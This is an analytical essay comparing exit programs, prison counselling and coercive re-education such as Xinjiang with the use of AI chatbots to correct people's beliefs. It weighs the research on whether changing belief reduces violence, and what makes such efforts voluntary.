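# Deradicalization and Re-education Programs as Precedents for AI Belief Correction

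## Three kinds of program and their AI counterpart

A deradicalization program tries to change the beliefs of people whom someone, usually a government, regards as extremists. Police forces, prisons, clergy and charities all run such programs, and their methods range from a phone line for neo-Nazis who want to leave the movement to the mass detention of a religious minority. Language models can now also try to change people's beliefs, by arguing with them and presenting evidence for as long as they continue the conversation. It is hard to say whether this resembles the phone line, the detention centre or neither without first distinguishing the older programs from one another.

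### Leaving a group and ceasing to believe

Terrorism researchers distinguish disengagement from deradicalization, which people conflate in everyday speech. Disengagement means stopping violence or leaving a violent group, whether or not beliefs change. Deradicalization means changing the beliefs that justified the violence or the membership.

Suppose Jonas, a 26-year-old man, belongs to a neo-Nazi group in a small German town. With his girlfriend expecting a child and a friend newly in prison, he stops turning up. He moves away, finds work and never hits anyone again, but he still believes everything the group taught him about race and says so when he drinks. Jonas has disengaged without deradicalizing. Suppose instead that he works nights beside a Syrian colleague, comes to like him, reads a little, and after a year no longer believes any of what the group taught him. He still marches with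 the group on Saturdays because all his friends are in it and he fears what they do to people who quit, so his conduct hasn't changed even though his beliefs have.

Both versions have counterparts in the research. The psychologist John Horgan interviewed former members of more than a dozen radical and extremist movements between 2006 and 2008. His *Deradicalization or Disengagement?* (2008) reports that almost all of them had disengaged, but that he could describe none as deradicalized. Some of the ways out he lists involve no change of heart, such as arrest, expulsion for misusing the movement's money or weapons, or an order from the leadership to stop fighting and put up election posters. *Dissecting Deradicalization* (Baaken, Korn and colleagues, 2020), written at a Berlin organisation that does deradicalization work, describes the opposite case, in which people lose faith in an ideology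 but stay in the group because their ties to other members outweigh their reasons for leaving. Its definition of deradicalization covers conduct as well as belief, so the Jonas who still marches would not qualify. A definition based on belief alone suits a comparison with AI better, because a chatbot may affect what Jonas thinks but has little influence over whom he spends his Saturdays with.

How much belief has to change is less settled. For Della Porta and LaFree (2012), in *Processes of Radicalization and De-Radicalization*, the core of the matter is a reduction in the use of political violence. Popp, Canna and Day (2020), in *Common Characteristics of “Successful” Deradicalization Programs of the Past*, a study for the US military, ask for a shift in attitude away from supporting violence as a means to political ends. Boucek, Rabasa and colleagues (2011), in *Deradicalizing Islamist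 Extremists*, go further and require that the person reject the extremist ideology and embrace mainstream values. Suppose that the Jonas who moved away comes to think violence wrong, but votes for the most nationalist party on the ballot and wants foreigners gone by lawful means. On the military study's definition he has deradicalized. On the definition that requires mainstream values he has not, and perhaps never will. It is one thing to ask a man to stop endorsing violence and quite another to ask him to agree with the majority, and the same word covers both requests. (Practitioners also dispute whether a program needs to touch beliefs at all, so long as the violence stops.)

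### A short history of the word

The word "deradicalization" is older than the programs. The political scientist Robert Tucker used it in *The Deradicalization of Marxist Movements* (1967) to describe how revolutionary movements settle down and accommodate themselves to the existing world, without anyone running a program to change them. His main case was the Soviet Union after Stalin, where Khrushchev told the 1956 party congress that war was no longer inevitable even while "imperialism" survived.

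"Radicalization" came into use separately. Della Porta and LaFree trace it to research on political violence in the democracies of the 1970s, where it described a gradual escalation between protest movements and the state. That research examined the conduct of the police as much as that of the protesters. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and especially after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, officials began applying the word to individuals. Rik Coolsaet tells this history in Busher, Malkki and Marsden's *Routledge Handbook on Radicalisation and Countering Radicalisation* (2024). Two months after the Madrid bombings, the European Union's two counterterrorism committees wrote a confidential assessment, the first official EU document to mention radicalization in connection with terrorism. The officials knew that the term simplified a great deal, but they liked it partly because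 the obvious alternative, "root causes", sounded to some governments like an excuse for terrorism.

In 2008, a group of experts that the European Commission had appointed two years earlier reported that academics did not use the term consistently. The group also found it easy to confuse with "radicalism", a legitimate current of political thought that survives in the names of some European parties. It proposed "socialisation to extremism which manifests itself in terrorism" instead, which was more exact but did not catch on.

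Once officials thought of radicalization as a process inside a person, it was natural to look for a way to reverse it. Yemen's Committee for Dialogue was already sending Islamic clerics to debate jihadists in prison, hoping to undo their attachment to the ideology. Other governments adopted parts of the scheme with little regard for its limitations, and Horgan calls it "the spark that lit the fire". By 2008 deradicalization was, in his phrase, "the latest buzzword in counterterrorism", but not everyone accepted the label. The Saudi government used the Arabic for "rehabilitation". A radical Sunni preacher in Tripoli, Lebanon, told Horgan that he preferred "reforming", because talk of deradicalizing people is offensive if there is nothing wrong with being radical. Horgan also objected to the term, and in a later article, *Fully Operational?*, he still thought "deradicalization programs" a misleading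 name.

### Three families of program

The programs' names are poor guides, so it is safer to sort them by who starts the process, what people lose by refusing, and what the organisers hope to change.

An exit program helps people who have decided, or are close to deciding, to leave an extremist group. The best-known German example is EXIT-Germany, founded by Bernd Wagner, a criminologist and former police detective, and Ingo Hasselbach, a former neo-Nazi leader. The group says in *We Provide Ways Out Of Extremism* that it has supported people leaving the far right since the summer of 2000. The member makes the first contact. The Local reported that emails and phone calls follow, then meetings and counselling, and sometimes a new identity arranged with the police, because former comrades can be dangerous. A caller who refuses help is no worse off than before. The program first changes the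 person's circumstances: his friends, his safety and often his address. It also addresses his worldview, though more with some people than with others. CBS News reported that some callers were ready to quit at once and the group helped them leave quietly, while others wanted to talk through the whole ideology.

Counselling-based deradicalization tries to change the beliefs themselves. A state offers people in custody or under supervision conversations with a cleric, a psychologist or a mentor. Examples include the Yemeni dialogues and the much larger Saudi program that followed. In the ideal case, as Horgan describes it, the prisoner comes to accept that pursuing his aims through terrorism was illegitimate and immoral. Prisoners can usually refuse to take part, but some programs require an apparent shift in attitude and behaviour before release, which gives every participant a reason to display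 one. Suedfeld, Grunert and Morrison, in *Deradicalization in history and psychology*, note that several researchers doubt the usefulness of release as an incentive for that kind of change.

Coercive re-education is a state campaign that confines or threatens people to replace their political or religious beliefs with approved ones. The main recent case is Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities sent Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities to what they called vocational education and training centres. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), examined the system through official documents, satellite images and 40 interviews, 26 of them with people who said they had been detained or had worked in such facilities. In a passage that Atlas News reproduces, OHCHR found that a person could be sent to a centre for any act that the authorities might interpret as "terrorism"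 or "extremism", whether or not they were prosecuted. It also found that the law left unclear how long a stay could last and how officials decided that someone was sufficiently "educated" to leave, so a person who refused to change their beliefs could be held with no fixed end date.

Real programs do not fit neatly into these categories. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Verfassungsschutz, runs an exit program. Its *Exit programme for right-wing extremists* promises contact without obligation, free advice and help with debts or addiction, along with a reappraisal of the participant's ideology. Joining is voluntary, but the agency also monitors extremists. A defendant who calls a charity's exit program the week before his sentencing also volunteers, but he may hope for a lighter sentence.

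The vocabulary makes the kinds of program even harder to tell apart. Popp and colleagues looked for lessons in 30 historical cases, including EXIT-Germany, the Saudi counselling program, the de-Nazification of Germany after 1945 and "China's activities against Uighurs", which they marked as having too little information to judge its success. CSW's *UN alleges China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022), a statement from a group that campaigns for religious freedom, reports that the Chinese government answered OHCHR by describing the detentions as part of a programme of "de-radicalisation" and vocational training. The same label therefore covers the phone line in Berlin and the centres in Xinjiang, although they differ in what happens to a person who refuses.

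### AI belief correction

AI belief correction is the use of an AI system to move a person away from a belief that the system's deployer considers false or harmful. It does not include correcting errors in AI systems themselves. In a debunking dialogue, the person states a belief and the AI model is instructed to argue against it with evidence.

People are asking about AI belief correction now because experiments have shown that a few minutes of conversation with an AI system can weaken beliefs that many had thought argument couldn't change. These systems already talk with a huge number of people, so a company or government could attempt cheaply and at scale what clerics and counsellors have done one person at a time.

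"Correction" is a loaded word, as "deradicalization" was for the preacher in Tripoli. Using it assumes that the person is wrong and that the deployer can know this. That is often true. A man who believes that vaccines contain tracking chips, for example, has made a mistake that evidence can correct. It is much less clear what evidence would correct a religious conviction or a view about immigration, yet the same software could target either if one line of its instructions were changed. The technology also doesn't determine which kind of program it belongs to. Someone who asks a chatbot to test his opinions is in roughly the same position as a caller to an exit program, unlike a prisoner whose parole board reads the transcripts.

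### Extremists and dissenters

A dissenter is a person, violent or not, whose political, religious or moral beliefs conflict with those of the majority or the authorities. A pacifist in a country at war and someone who plants a bomb at a recruiting office are both dissenters. "Extremist" is a narrower and less neutral word. Authorities apply it to groups of dissenters they consider dangerous. Few people call themselves extremists, and those given the label often dispute it.

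Even careful definitions of radicalism depend on what the authority wants to protect. Baaken and colleagues, writing for European societies, count as radical anyone who expressly rejects the liberal democratic order or seeks to eliminate it, violently or not, and they do not require a complete extremist worldview. Many readers in a democracy will find this definition reasonable, but a one-party state could substitute its own order and use the definition to classify democrats as radical.

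China's campaign in Xinjiang reached well beyond terrorism. The government reported thousands of attacks between 1990 and 2016, with hundreds of police officers among the dead. But its official tally of the campaign, from a 2019 government paper cited by OHCHR, lists 12,995 arrested terrorists, 30,645 people punished for "illegal religious activities" and 345,229 confiscated copies of religious material. OHCHR judged that the policy rested on "vague and broad concepts". *Unconscionably Delayed UN Report Rebukes China’s False Narrative on Xinjiang*, by the human rights group CHRD, lists that finding first. Programs in democracies have drawn similar complaints. Coolsaet records that the writer Arun Kundnani equated Britain's counter-radicalisation programme, Prevent, with mass surveillance of Muslims. This charge is far less serious than those against China, but it also concerns officials deciding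 whose opinions are a warning sign.

An AI system that corrects beliefs needs a source for its list of wrong beliefs, so it inherits this dispute as well as the older programs' methods. Three questions matter for anyone learning from those programs. What makes it legitimate to try to change someone's beliefs, and does the answer differ for a volunteer, a prisoner and a member of the public using a chatbot? How could anyone tell whether the attempt had worked, when people can pretend to a counsellor or a chatbot that they have changed their minds? Which features of the exit program, the prison dialogue and the re-education centre would an AI version share?

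## Changing conduct and changing belief

A government that wants fewer attacks could leave beliefs alone. It could find a former militant a flat and a job, move him away from his old friends and let him think what he likes. The argument that this would not be enough goes roughly as follows:

1. People commit extremist violence because their beliefs justify it.
2. Someone who gives up violence but keeps those beliefs still has the justification, so he may go back.
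3. Changing the beliefs would make him less likely to go back.

If all this is right, a program meant to stop the violence for good has to change beliefs. Rashad Ali, who works with radicalized young people in Britain for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, takes this view in ADF's *Programs to Deradicalize Extremists Are Necessary and Imperfect*, calling it dangerous to stop at disengagement because "you're just containing it and incubating it". The Jonas who moved away from his neo-Nazi group but kept its ideas about race is harmless while he has a job and a girlfriend. If he loses both and an old comrade calls, nothing in his opinions will hold him back. Ali asks only for some discussion, "even if it's minimal", of what drew the person in.

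### Do the beliefs produce the violence?

The psychologist McCauley (2020), in *The ABC Model*, estimates that 99 percent of people with extreme beliefs never move to extreme action. Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic (2025), in *Seeing through Troubled Water*, cite research in which 8 percent of Muslim Americans thought violence in defence of Islam was sometimes justified, while 0.01 percent engaged in terrorism. Even if everyone who engaged in terrorism also approved of such violence, only about one approving person in 800 would act, so persuading 800 randomly chosen sympathisers to give up their approval would stop, on average, one terrorist at most.

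This arithmetic is a good reason not to try to correct a whole population's opinions, but it matters less in a prison, where the participants have already acted. Belief could still contribute to violence even if most believers are never violent, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. A better test of this compares extremists who used violence with extremists who didn't. Bastiaens and colleagues report one such comparison, in which Jaskoski and colleagues interviewed 129 former radicals and extremists from twelve countries. Of the 30 who had committed violence, 87 percent had supported it, but so had 76 percent of the others. With so few people in the violent group, the gap could easily be due to chance.

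Some people also plan violence first and find the ideology later. The man who drove a truck into a crowd in Nice in July 2016, killing 86 people, had been planning the attack for up to a year. He had returned to practising Islam only three months before the attack, and signs of religious radicalization appeared in the last two weeks. McCauley lists several reasons for joining a militant group that require no doctrine, including a personal grudge, love for a member, loneliness and a taste for risk.

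Other attackers do act on their beliefs. Even McCauley, who thinks governments worry too much about ideology, describes Clayton Waagner, who felt he had to do something to save infants. Waagner left his wife and children and twice shut down American abortion clinics by posting letters filled with fake anthrax. Peter Neumann, a scholar of radicalization, also objects that ideology explains why one group chooses peaceful resistance and another chooses terrorism. Bastiaens and colleagues concede that this may be true of groups, but reply that nobody has shown how ideology explains why one member attacks and another stays at home.

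Schuurman, Carthy and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings*, give belief a larger role. They compared 103 right-wing and jihadist extremists who had been involved in terrorist violence with 103 who had not, and found that many commonly suspected background factors did not distinguish the two groups. They concluded that radicalization may have less to do with past misfortunes than with changes in thinking that lead people to reinterpret their lives in terms of an ideology. But everyone in the sample was already an extremist, so this does more to explain how people become extremists than why half of them became involved in violence. The argument's first step seems to hold for only some violent people, so a program has to find out whether it holds for the people it is dealing with.

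### Do people who keep their beliefs go back?

Nearly all the former members Horgan interviewed had stopped taking part without changing their beliefs. The criminologist Andrew Silke, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that many prisoners, perhaps most, also stay highly sympathetic to the cause but no longer think violence is the best way to serve it, or are no longer willing to break the law themselves. His best-known example is Martin McGuinness, a former chief of staff of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), who rose to one of the most senior posts in Northern Ireland's government without attending a deradicalization program. Silke adds that nobody proposed sending moderate republicans into the prisons to persuade IRA members that they had misread Irish republicanism.

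Two of the schemes Silke considers most successful did not try to change prisoners' political opinions. In 1982 Spain began offering early release to some prisoners from the Basque separatist group ETA who had not been convicted of causing death or serious injury. They had to renounce violence, break with the organisation, promise to obey the law and acknowledge the suffering they had caused. An Italian law of 1987 let terrorist prisoners work outside prison if they cut their ties, showed remorse and confessed fully, including to crimes they had not been convicted of. The prisoners had already decided to stop, and the schemes gave them a way to do it. Both schemes still required prisoners to change their attitude to violence or to their own crimes, or at least to profess a change.

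The best evidence on the other side is a study Horgan co-wrote. *Returning to the Fight* (Altier, Boyle and Horgan, 2020) examined 87 autobiographical accounts by people from more than seventy terrorist groups. Radical beliefs and connections to associates who were still involved made a return to terrorism more likely. Once the researchers controlled for these, marriage, children and employment did not commonly protect people, at least in the short term. This counts against the view that a job can substitute for a change of belief. However, people who publish their life stories are an unusual group, and those in this sample returned to violence at a relatively high rate. Someone who went back also has a reason to write that he never stopped believing, because it makes his story more coherent.

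*Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) reviews other studies and finds that they also consistently associate strong radical beliefs and surviving ties to terrorist networks with a higher risk of returning to terrorism, though only 2.5 percent of the convicted terrorists in the paper's own sample were convicted of terrorism again. Ali therefore has a point, since people who keep their beliefs are probably at greater risk than people who lose them, even though most of them never return to terrorism.

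### Does changing a belief change what people do?

A belief can accompany a risk without being the right thing to change. Horgan argues this in *What makes a terrorist stop being a terrorist?*, an article in The Week. He writes that attitudes and behaviour match up poorly even in the best of circumstances, and he sees little evidence that people stay out of terrorism because someone taught them to think differently. He recalls a prisoner who chose to stay in detention because his family was waiting outside to take him straight back to the militants. A man in that position could lose all his extremist beliefs and still be at high risk.

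Saying that attitudes predict behaviour "poorly" slightly overstates the psychology. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined reviews covering 426 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and later behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that attitudes account for about 9 percent of the differences in people's behaviour. Experiments are more encouraging. In 87 interventions that changed attitudes, the average shift was 0.47 standard deviations, and behaviour then shifted by 0.38. Attitudes also predict behaviour better when they are stable, extreme or rooted in morality, as an extremist's often are.

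But much of this research concerns exercise, diet and cancer screening. Unlike taking up exercise, leaving an armed group depends on what the group does next. The interventions also worked better when they encouraged people to do something than when they asked them to stop, and a deradicalization program aims to get people to stop.

Psychologists also separate attitudes from beliefs. An attitude is an evaluation of something as good or bad, while a belief is a judgement about what is probably true. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025), in *Beliefs and Belief-to-Behavior Inferences*, report an average correlation with behaviour of only 0.17 for beliefs, against 0.45 for habits. They argue that a belief guides action when people infer from it that they should do something, which they often do not. Jonas may think that a secret elite runs the banks and conclude only that he dislikes banks.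 Talking him out of the theory would then correct his belief but would not make anyone safer.

By the same reasoning, the beliefs most worth changing are those closest to the act. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, reviewed 127 studies and found a correlation of 0.48 between support for radical violence and a stated willingness to take part in it. That is high for the field, although saying that one would fight is very different from fighting. They also judged that the attitudes they examined as risk factors have effects too small for programs to reduce the risk much by targeting them.

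McCauley reports that British parole officers who supervise people convicted of terrorism offences have found it useful to stop arguing about grievances. They admit that Western forces have done terrible things in Muslim countries, then ask whether bombing civilians does anything to lessen Muslim suffering, and what might work better. McCauley calls this giving up on the deradicalization of opinion, but the officers are still trying to change one opinion, the belief that violence helps. McCauley also suggests using the tactic with right-wing militants who fear that immigrants are replacing white Americans. But an officer who concedes that grievance to win a hearing may also strengthen it. McCauley offers no trial of the method in either setting.

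### Belief as one route among several

*The Attitudes-Behaviors Corrective (ABC) Model of Violent Extremism* (Khalil, Horgan and Zeuthen, 2022) plots sympathy for ideologically justified violence on one axis and involvement in it on the other, to distinguish belief from conduct. A person can move along either axis without moving along the other. Repression and discrimination mostly affect sympathy. Involvement usually requires a more personal motive, such as money, status or revenge, and access to a recruiter or a weapon makes it easier.

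If the aim is to reduce involvement, changing belief is one possible means. A program can then state what change each activity should produce in the person and what violence should stop as a result. Moving to another town would cut Jonas off from his old network. Work would meet a need for money and something to do all day. Fatherhood might give him an identity he prefers to being a fighter, and a counsellor might change his beliefs about violence. Each of these is a separate guess about why he was violent, and any of them could be wrong.

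*Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) reviewed programs that tailor their help to each participant. It found no clearly defined account of how the help was supposed to work, and no study of effectiveness rigorous enough to include. When a program combines several kinds of help, it is also hard to learn which ones matter. Omar Ashour, who studies deradicalization at the University of Exeter, told ADF that he knew of no successful case without inducements, which ranged from better prison conditions to a share of political power. Silke suspects that in the prison programs, early release and help with jobs and housing do more than the religious dialogue that gets the publicity. If every program that debates theology also offers a way out of prison, we can learn very little from its graduates' good conduct about the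 effect of the debate.

Many programs in Western democracies leave ideology out for a different reason. People there doubt that the state has any right to change a person's political or religious beliefs, so officials work on conduct or describe their aims in vaguer terms. Danish prison programs, for instance, forbid mentors to ask certain questions that might intrude on a prisoner's political opinions. State programs usually take the law as their boundary, so they tend to start late and end once the person has stayed out of trouble for long enough. Because these limits come from doubts about the state's rights, they aren't evidence that beliefs don't matter or that trying to change them doesn't work.

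### A peaceful believer and a violent sceptic

Suppose Jonas left two people behind in his group. Dieter is 70 and believes all of its ideology. He has said for fifty years that only people of German descent should vote, but he has never hit anyone or helped anyone who did. Marco is 22 and joined after serving time for assault. He likes the company and the fights, but couldn't explain the ideology.

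People running a program to change extremist beliefs would choose Dieter, while those running a program to stop violence would choose Marco. Marco is the more familiar figure in the research. In *Risk Matrix for Violent Radicalization*, Ivaskevics and Haller compared 1,240 violent American extremists with 908 non-violent ones. They found that the violent extremists typically came from criminal rather than radical backgrounds, radicalized later in life and played minor roles. The non-violent ones more often came from families with a radical tradition, and they held leading positions.

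That last detail complicates Dieter's case. If he led the group and sent Marco out to fight, he would be responsible for violence without throwing a punch, but sending Marco would be conduct, which the police could deal with. The case is harder if Dieter gives no orders but his approval makes fighters feel important. Bastiaens and colleagues attribute to Khalil the argument that a community's support for violence can raise the rewards for committing it, even for people who hardly share the ideas. Changing Dieter's mind might then do some good indirectly. But it would be a slow and uncertain way to stop Marco, and it would mean treating a man who has broken no law as a security problem because of his opinions.

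### Methods that act only on belief

A cleric or chatbot that only debates can affect just one part of the chain. Either could win every argument with Marco and change nothing, because he fights for other reasons. Changing Dieter's beliefs completely might prevent little or no violence. Debate is more likely to help with the Jonas who moved away, since he has already left and his remaining beliefs may be what would take him back. It is also more likely to help with someone like Waagner, who acted alone out of conviction, but such a person is hard to find in time among the many who share his opinions and will never act on them.

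In most prison programs, clerics work alongside other staff who deal with prisoners' work, family and release, but a chatbot on a website has no such support unless someone arranges it.

Anyone using either method also has to choose which belief to argue about. A study by Altier, Horgan and colleagues, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, found that people left mostly because they were disillusioned with the group's strategy, its leaders, its other members or their own daily tasks. These beliefs concern the organisation more than the doctrine, and a person can revise them without giving up his politics or his religion. A conversation about whether the leaders deserve his loyalty therefore seems more likely to get him to leave than one about whether his view of history is correct. Someone would need to follow what he did over the next few years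 to find out whether the conversation had worked, because his answers at the end of it would show only what he said he believed.

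## Voluntary exit from extremist groups

Exit programs can help frightened people move to a new address as well as challenge their beliefs. They work with people who have asked for help, so they trouble critics less than most attempts to change an extremist's mind. People use the word "voluntary" loosely, but here it means that the person makes contact himself, suffers no penalty for refusing help and can stop at any time. A man who calls because he has doubts, talks to a counsellor for three months and then stops calling without consequences meets all three conditions. A prisoner who asks for counselling and then finds that dropping out would delay his release does not, because he is no longer free to stop.

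### From parents' groups to a hotline

Exit work began with children who had not asked to leave extremist groups. In 1995 and 1996, Norwegian police made mass arrests among racist youths in Oslo and Kristiansand, some of them 13 or younger. Worried parents turned to Tore Bjørgo, a researcher who was studying how young people join and leave such groups. He and two police officers developed networks in which parents shared information, agreed on common rules and warned one another about upcoming concerts and fights. By mid-2000, about 130 parents of 100 children had taken part, and only about ten of the children were still in the racist scene. The organisers did not credit the networks with all of these departures, and they had much less success with older, committed neo-Nazis.

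Exit Sweden, which the former neo-Nazi Kent Lindahl started in 1998, worked directly with members who got in touch. Each had a contact person they could phone day or night, and several of the staff had left the movement themselves. Members first left the movement in practice, then found housing and an income. Many began to reflect on the violence and the ideology only after that.

By 2001, 133 people had turned to Exit Sweden, and 125 of them had left the movement. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Costa, Liberado and colleagues, 2021) describes the same 125 people as believed to have moved away from an extremist viewpoint, which is a claim about belief rather than membership. It adds that only 15 participants had been involved for more than a year, and that Swedish data protection law hindered later follow-up.

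*Exit neo-Nazism* (Bjørgo, 2002) traces the approach from Norway through Sweden to Germany, where EXIT-Germany adopted it in 2000. EXIT-Germany's co-founder Bernd Wagner had put neo-Nazis in prison as an East German detective and concluded that prosecution was necessary but did not change their beliefs. Wagner knew the other founder, Ingo Hasselbach, from his police work. When Hasselbach wanted to leave the movement in 1993, finding help from someone trustworthy was largely a matter of chance, according to *Ausstieg aus dem Extremismus* (Krause and Wagner, 2023), EXIT-Germany's own account of its casework.

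### One exit from start to finish

Steven Hartung discovered Nazism at 13 through far-right bands, and by 23 he was leading a group in Thuringia that routinely started street fights. All his friends were in the movement. The Forward's *How To Leave the Neo-Nazis in Two Easy Lessons* describes how he began to doubt the group's logic as he grew older and learned more. In 2011 Fabian Wichmann, a counsellor at EXIT-Germany, helped him leave.

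When someone in Hartung's position gets in touch, the staff check his identity and whether his reasons for leaving are plausible, because a caller could be trying to find someone who has already left. From then on the client decides what happens. Krause and Wagner liken the staff to a client's lawyers, who act only on his instructions, except when they learn of a crime that the law obliges them to report.

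The staff also assess the danger, which depends mainly on the group he is leaving and how important he was to it. Some groups set up their own courts for traitors, threaten relatives and organise searches modelled on police manhunts. Women make up 20 to 30 percent of the charity's clients, and single mothers find it particularly hard to leave. A father who stays in the movement may keep custody or visiting rights, which tie the mother to him legally. Racist groups also accuse her of depriving the race of her children.

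Wichmann tells people to cut all ties with other neo-Nazis immediately. A few months after Hartung did so, he gave a television interview about leaving. Former comrades left dozens of abusive voicemails, and two days later he found an article on a neo-Nazi website calling for his murder. He moved to Jena, about 80 miles from his home town, and EXIT-Germany helped him get police protection. The charity also has contacts with employers and psychologists, but according to its *Aims*, it gives former extremists no money and does not shield them from prosecution.

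Counsellors address the ideology alongside the practical help. Wichmann says that counsellor and client have to discuss what the ideology meant, what its goal was and what the client's goal is now. These questions imply that the belief gave the client a purpose, so refuting it may leave him needing another one. Hartung enrolled in a philosophy and sociology degree. He later visited a squat in Berlin where African migrants faced deportation, and remarked that such people had once been his enemies.

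EXIT-Germany considers an exit complete when the person has overcome the ideology behind his actions. Leaving the group or renouncing violence is not enough, so the version of Jonas who moved away but kept his ideas about race would not qualify. The standard is demanding for a voluntary service, but a client who never meets it loses only the charity's help. Most cases take one to three years, and some reopen when new problems arise. By 2023 the charity had supported 902 exits, by its own count. In 17 cases the client quit, or staff ended the process because he was not serious about leaving. This number is probably low largely because everyone who starts has already decided to call.

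### What former members contribute

Felix Benneckenstein wrote songs for the far right until fellow neo-Nazis attacked a friend of his and he was jailed. He called EXIT-Germany, left with his girlfriend and now helps others leave in Bavaria. Callers know that they are "contacting a traitor", he told CBS News, so the call itself is a breach of loyalty. A former member understands what callers stand to lose and knows which problems come next. His own exit also shows that leaving is possible, and members who remember him from the movement may start to have doubts.

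*The Message* (Krause, Wagner and Wichmann, 2023) sets out EXIT-Germany's standards for public talks by former extremists. A speaker must have completed his exit, including the break with the ideology, and must want to speak and be stable enough to do it. His story must serve a larger message, that people can recognise a mistake and change. A counsellor accompanies him to his first talks, and his safety comes before any event. Some former members appear only anonymously, and others never speak publicly.

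The charity is similarly cautious with the audience, recommending that pupils attend by choice, that parents give consent for minors and that teachers discuss the talk with the class before and afterwards. A former member knows his own part of the movement but is not necessarily an expert on extremism in general. The charity does not expect one talk to change the thinking of pupils who already hold racist convictions. Krause and colleagues maintain, based on discussions and evaluations, that something always "sticks", but a pupil can remember a vivid story for years without changing his mind.

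### When an intelligence service answers the phone

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Verfassungsschutz, started its exit program in April 2001. The program runs a 24-hour hotline and gives each participant a personal exit plan. The government told the Bundestag in March 2018 that about 1,200 people had been in contact with the program since it began. *Aussteigerprogramm des Bundesamtes für Verfassungsschutz für Rechtsextremisten* (2023), a later government reply to parliament, reports that the hotline received about 230 calls from January 2018 to September 2023. The government put the number of people who left the far right through the program in the low double digits and withheld the exact number, partly to protect them. EXIT-Germany, by its own count, takes on 30 to 40 new cases every year.

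Formally, a caller to either organisation can refuse help or stop at any time, but one of them, the intelligence service, also collects information about the people he is leaving. When the program began, interior minister Otto Schily promised that leavers would not have to spy on the movement, though officials might still ask them what they knew. Parliament did not ban the recruitment of participants as informants by law until 2015. The government says the service has never used participants as informants, but the ban does not prevent officials from learning a great deal from what participants tell their counsellors.

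Since 2023, the service has also approached right-wing extremists, looking for signs that they might want to leave. Someone it approaches has not contacted the service and may reasonably wonder whether refusing will bring more surveillance, even if nobody threatens it. The program is therefore voluntary in nearly the same sense as the charity's for people who ring the hotline, but only in the weaker sense that they can say no for people the service approaches.

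The charity has some ties to the state, since it receives public money, works with prisons and reports certain crimes. The person leaving probably cares most about what each organisation will do with the information he has given if he changes his mind.

### Defendants and teenagers

Suppose Marco, who joined Jonas's old group for the company and the fights, faces trial for another assault and calls an exit hotline on his lawyer's advice. He could reasonably hope that this would help his case. Jungle World, a German weekly, reported that Heinz Fromm, then head of the intelligence service, had said that leavers might in some circumstances get lighter sentences or have proceedings dropped. In 2023 the government told the Bundestag that people in custody or facing trial did occasionally contact the program. It kept no count of them and did not know whether taking part had affected any case.

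Marco makes the call himself, and if he doesn't call he gets the sentence he would have got anyway. That makes the prospect of leniency an offer and not a threat, so his first call is voluntary, however selfish his motive. His position changes once his lawyer has told the court about the program. If Marco stops going, the judge may hold it against him, and he has lost the freedom to stop. A program could restore it by telling the court nothing about his attendance, but it would then also remove his reason for calling. (Whether the staff could tell his sincerity from a performance is a separate problem.)

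Parents, schools and youth services also call EXIT-Germany about teenagers. When a teenager is already pushing his family away, the staff advise his parents on how to stay in contact, because they are often the only people who can still reach him. At this stage the parents are the volunteers, since nobody has yet asked their son to do anything and he may not know that anyone has called. If he later agrees to talk to a counsellor because his mother insists, he can stay silent, but he can't easily leave home to avoid her disappointment.

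Norwegian police developed an intervention in which an officer summons a child and his parents to a conversation. Taking part is voluntary, but its developers thought it probably worked best when the police issued the summons. If so, some of the effect comes from police authority, and calling it voluntary exit would be misleading. That does not make it wrong, since adults may properly put pressure on a 14-year-old that they could not put on a 30-year-old.

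### The centre at Pontourny

In September 2016 the French government opened a residential centre at Pontourny, in the Loire valley, for young adults who showed signs of jihadist radicalization but were not facing prosecution. It had 25 places, 27 staff and a program of up to ten months. According to an interim report for the French Senate, *désendoctrinement, désembrigadement et réinsertion des djihadistes en France et en Europe* (Benbassa and Troendlé, 2017), local state officials proposed names without telling the people concerned, then contacted 59 of them. Only 17 agreed to come. The counterterrorism coordination unit objected to six of those, partly because of ongoing investigations, and two withdrew, citing the centre's bad press.

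Nine people moved into France's only deradicalization centre, and none stayed longer than five months. By 3 February 2017 one resident remained, and less than three weeks later the centre was empty. The interior ministry announced its permanent closure that July. The Local's *France's only deradicalization centre is closing* (2017) also reports nine residents, none of whom finished.

The senators considered reliance on volunteers an intrinsic weakness, because residents could leave at any time. The interior ministry also stressed that the failed experiment had been purely voluntary, The Washington Times (2017) reported. But EXIT-Germany's clients can leave too, and few do. It probably matters more that EXIT-Germany's clients sought help themselves, whereas the French residents accepted an invitation from officials who had identified them as a risk.

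Pontourny was also far from the residents' homes and an hour's drive from the nearest Muslim place of worship. Three residents called themselves a gang of strict Salafists, and when one of them had to leave, the other two followed. Pontourny had so few residents and so many problems that it cannot show that voluntary programs fail. It does suggest that making a program optional does little good if the participants don't want to leave extremism.

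The French Sénat's final report, in July 2017, called the experiment a plain failure. The report also rejected the word "deradicalization" in favor of terms for escaping a movement's hold and renouncing violence, which did not require anyone to give up an ideology. EXIT-Germany would consider an exit incomplete if the person kept the ideology.

### People who have no doubts

Because participation is voluntary, the main limit of exit programs is whom they reach. Costa and colleagues explain that a program that waits for calls works almost entirely with people who have already expressed an interest in leaving. Germany's domestic intelligence service counted 50,250 right-wing extremists in 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Jung und rechtsextrem* (2025). EXIT-Germany takes on 30 to 40 new cases a year, fewer than one in a thousand of them, although other programs help some of the rest.

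EXIT-Germany tries to create doubts in extremists as well as waiting for doubts to arise. In 2011 its members went undercover to a far-right music festival and handed out 250 T-shirts with skulls and extremist slogans. The design came off in the wash and revealed a message that the wearer could change too, with an offer of help. The group hid the shirts' purpose until then, but each owner still had to decide whether to call.

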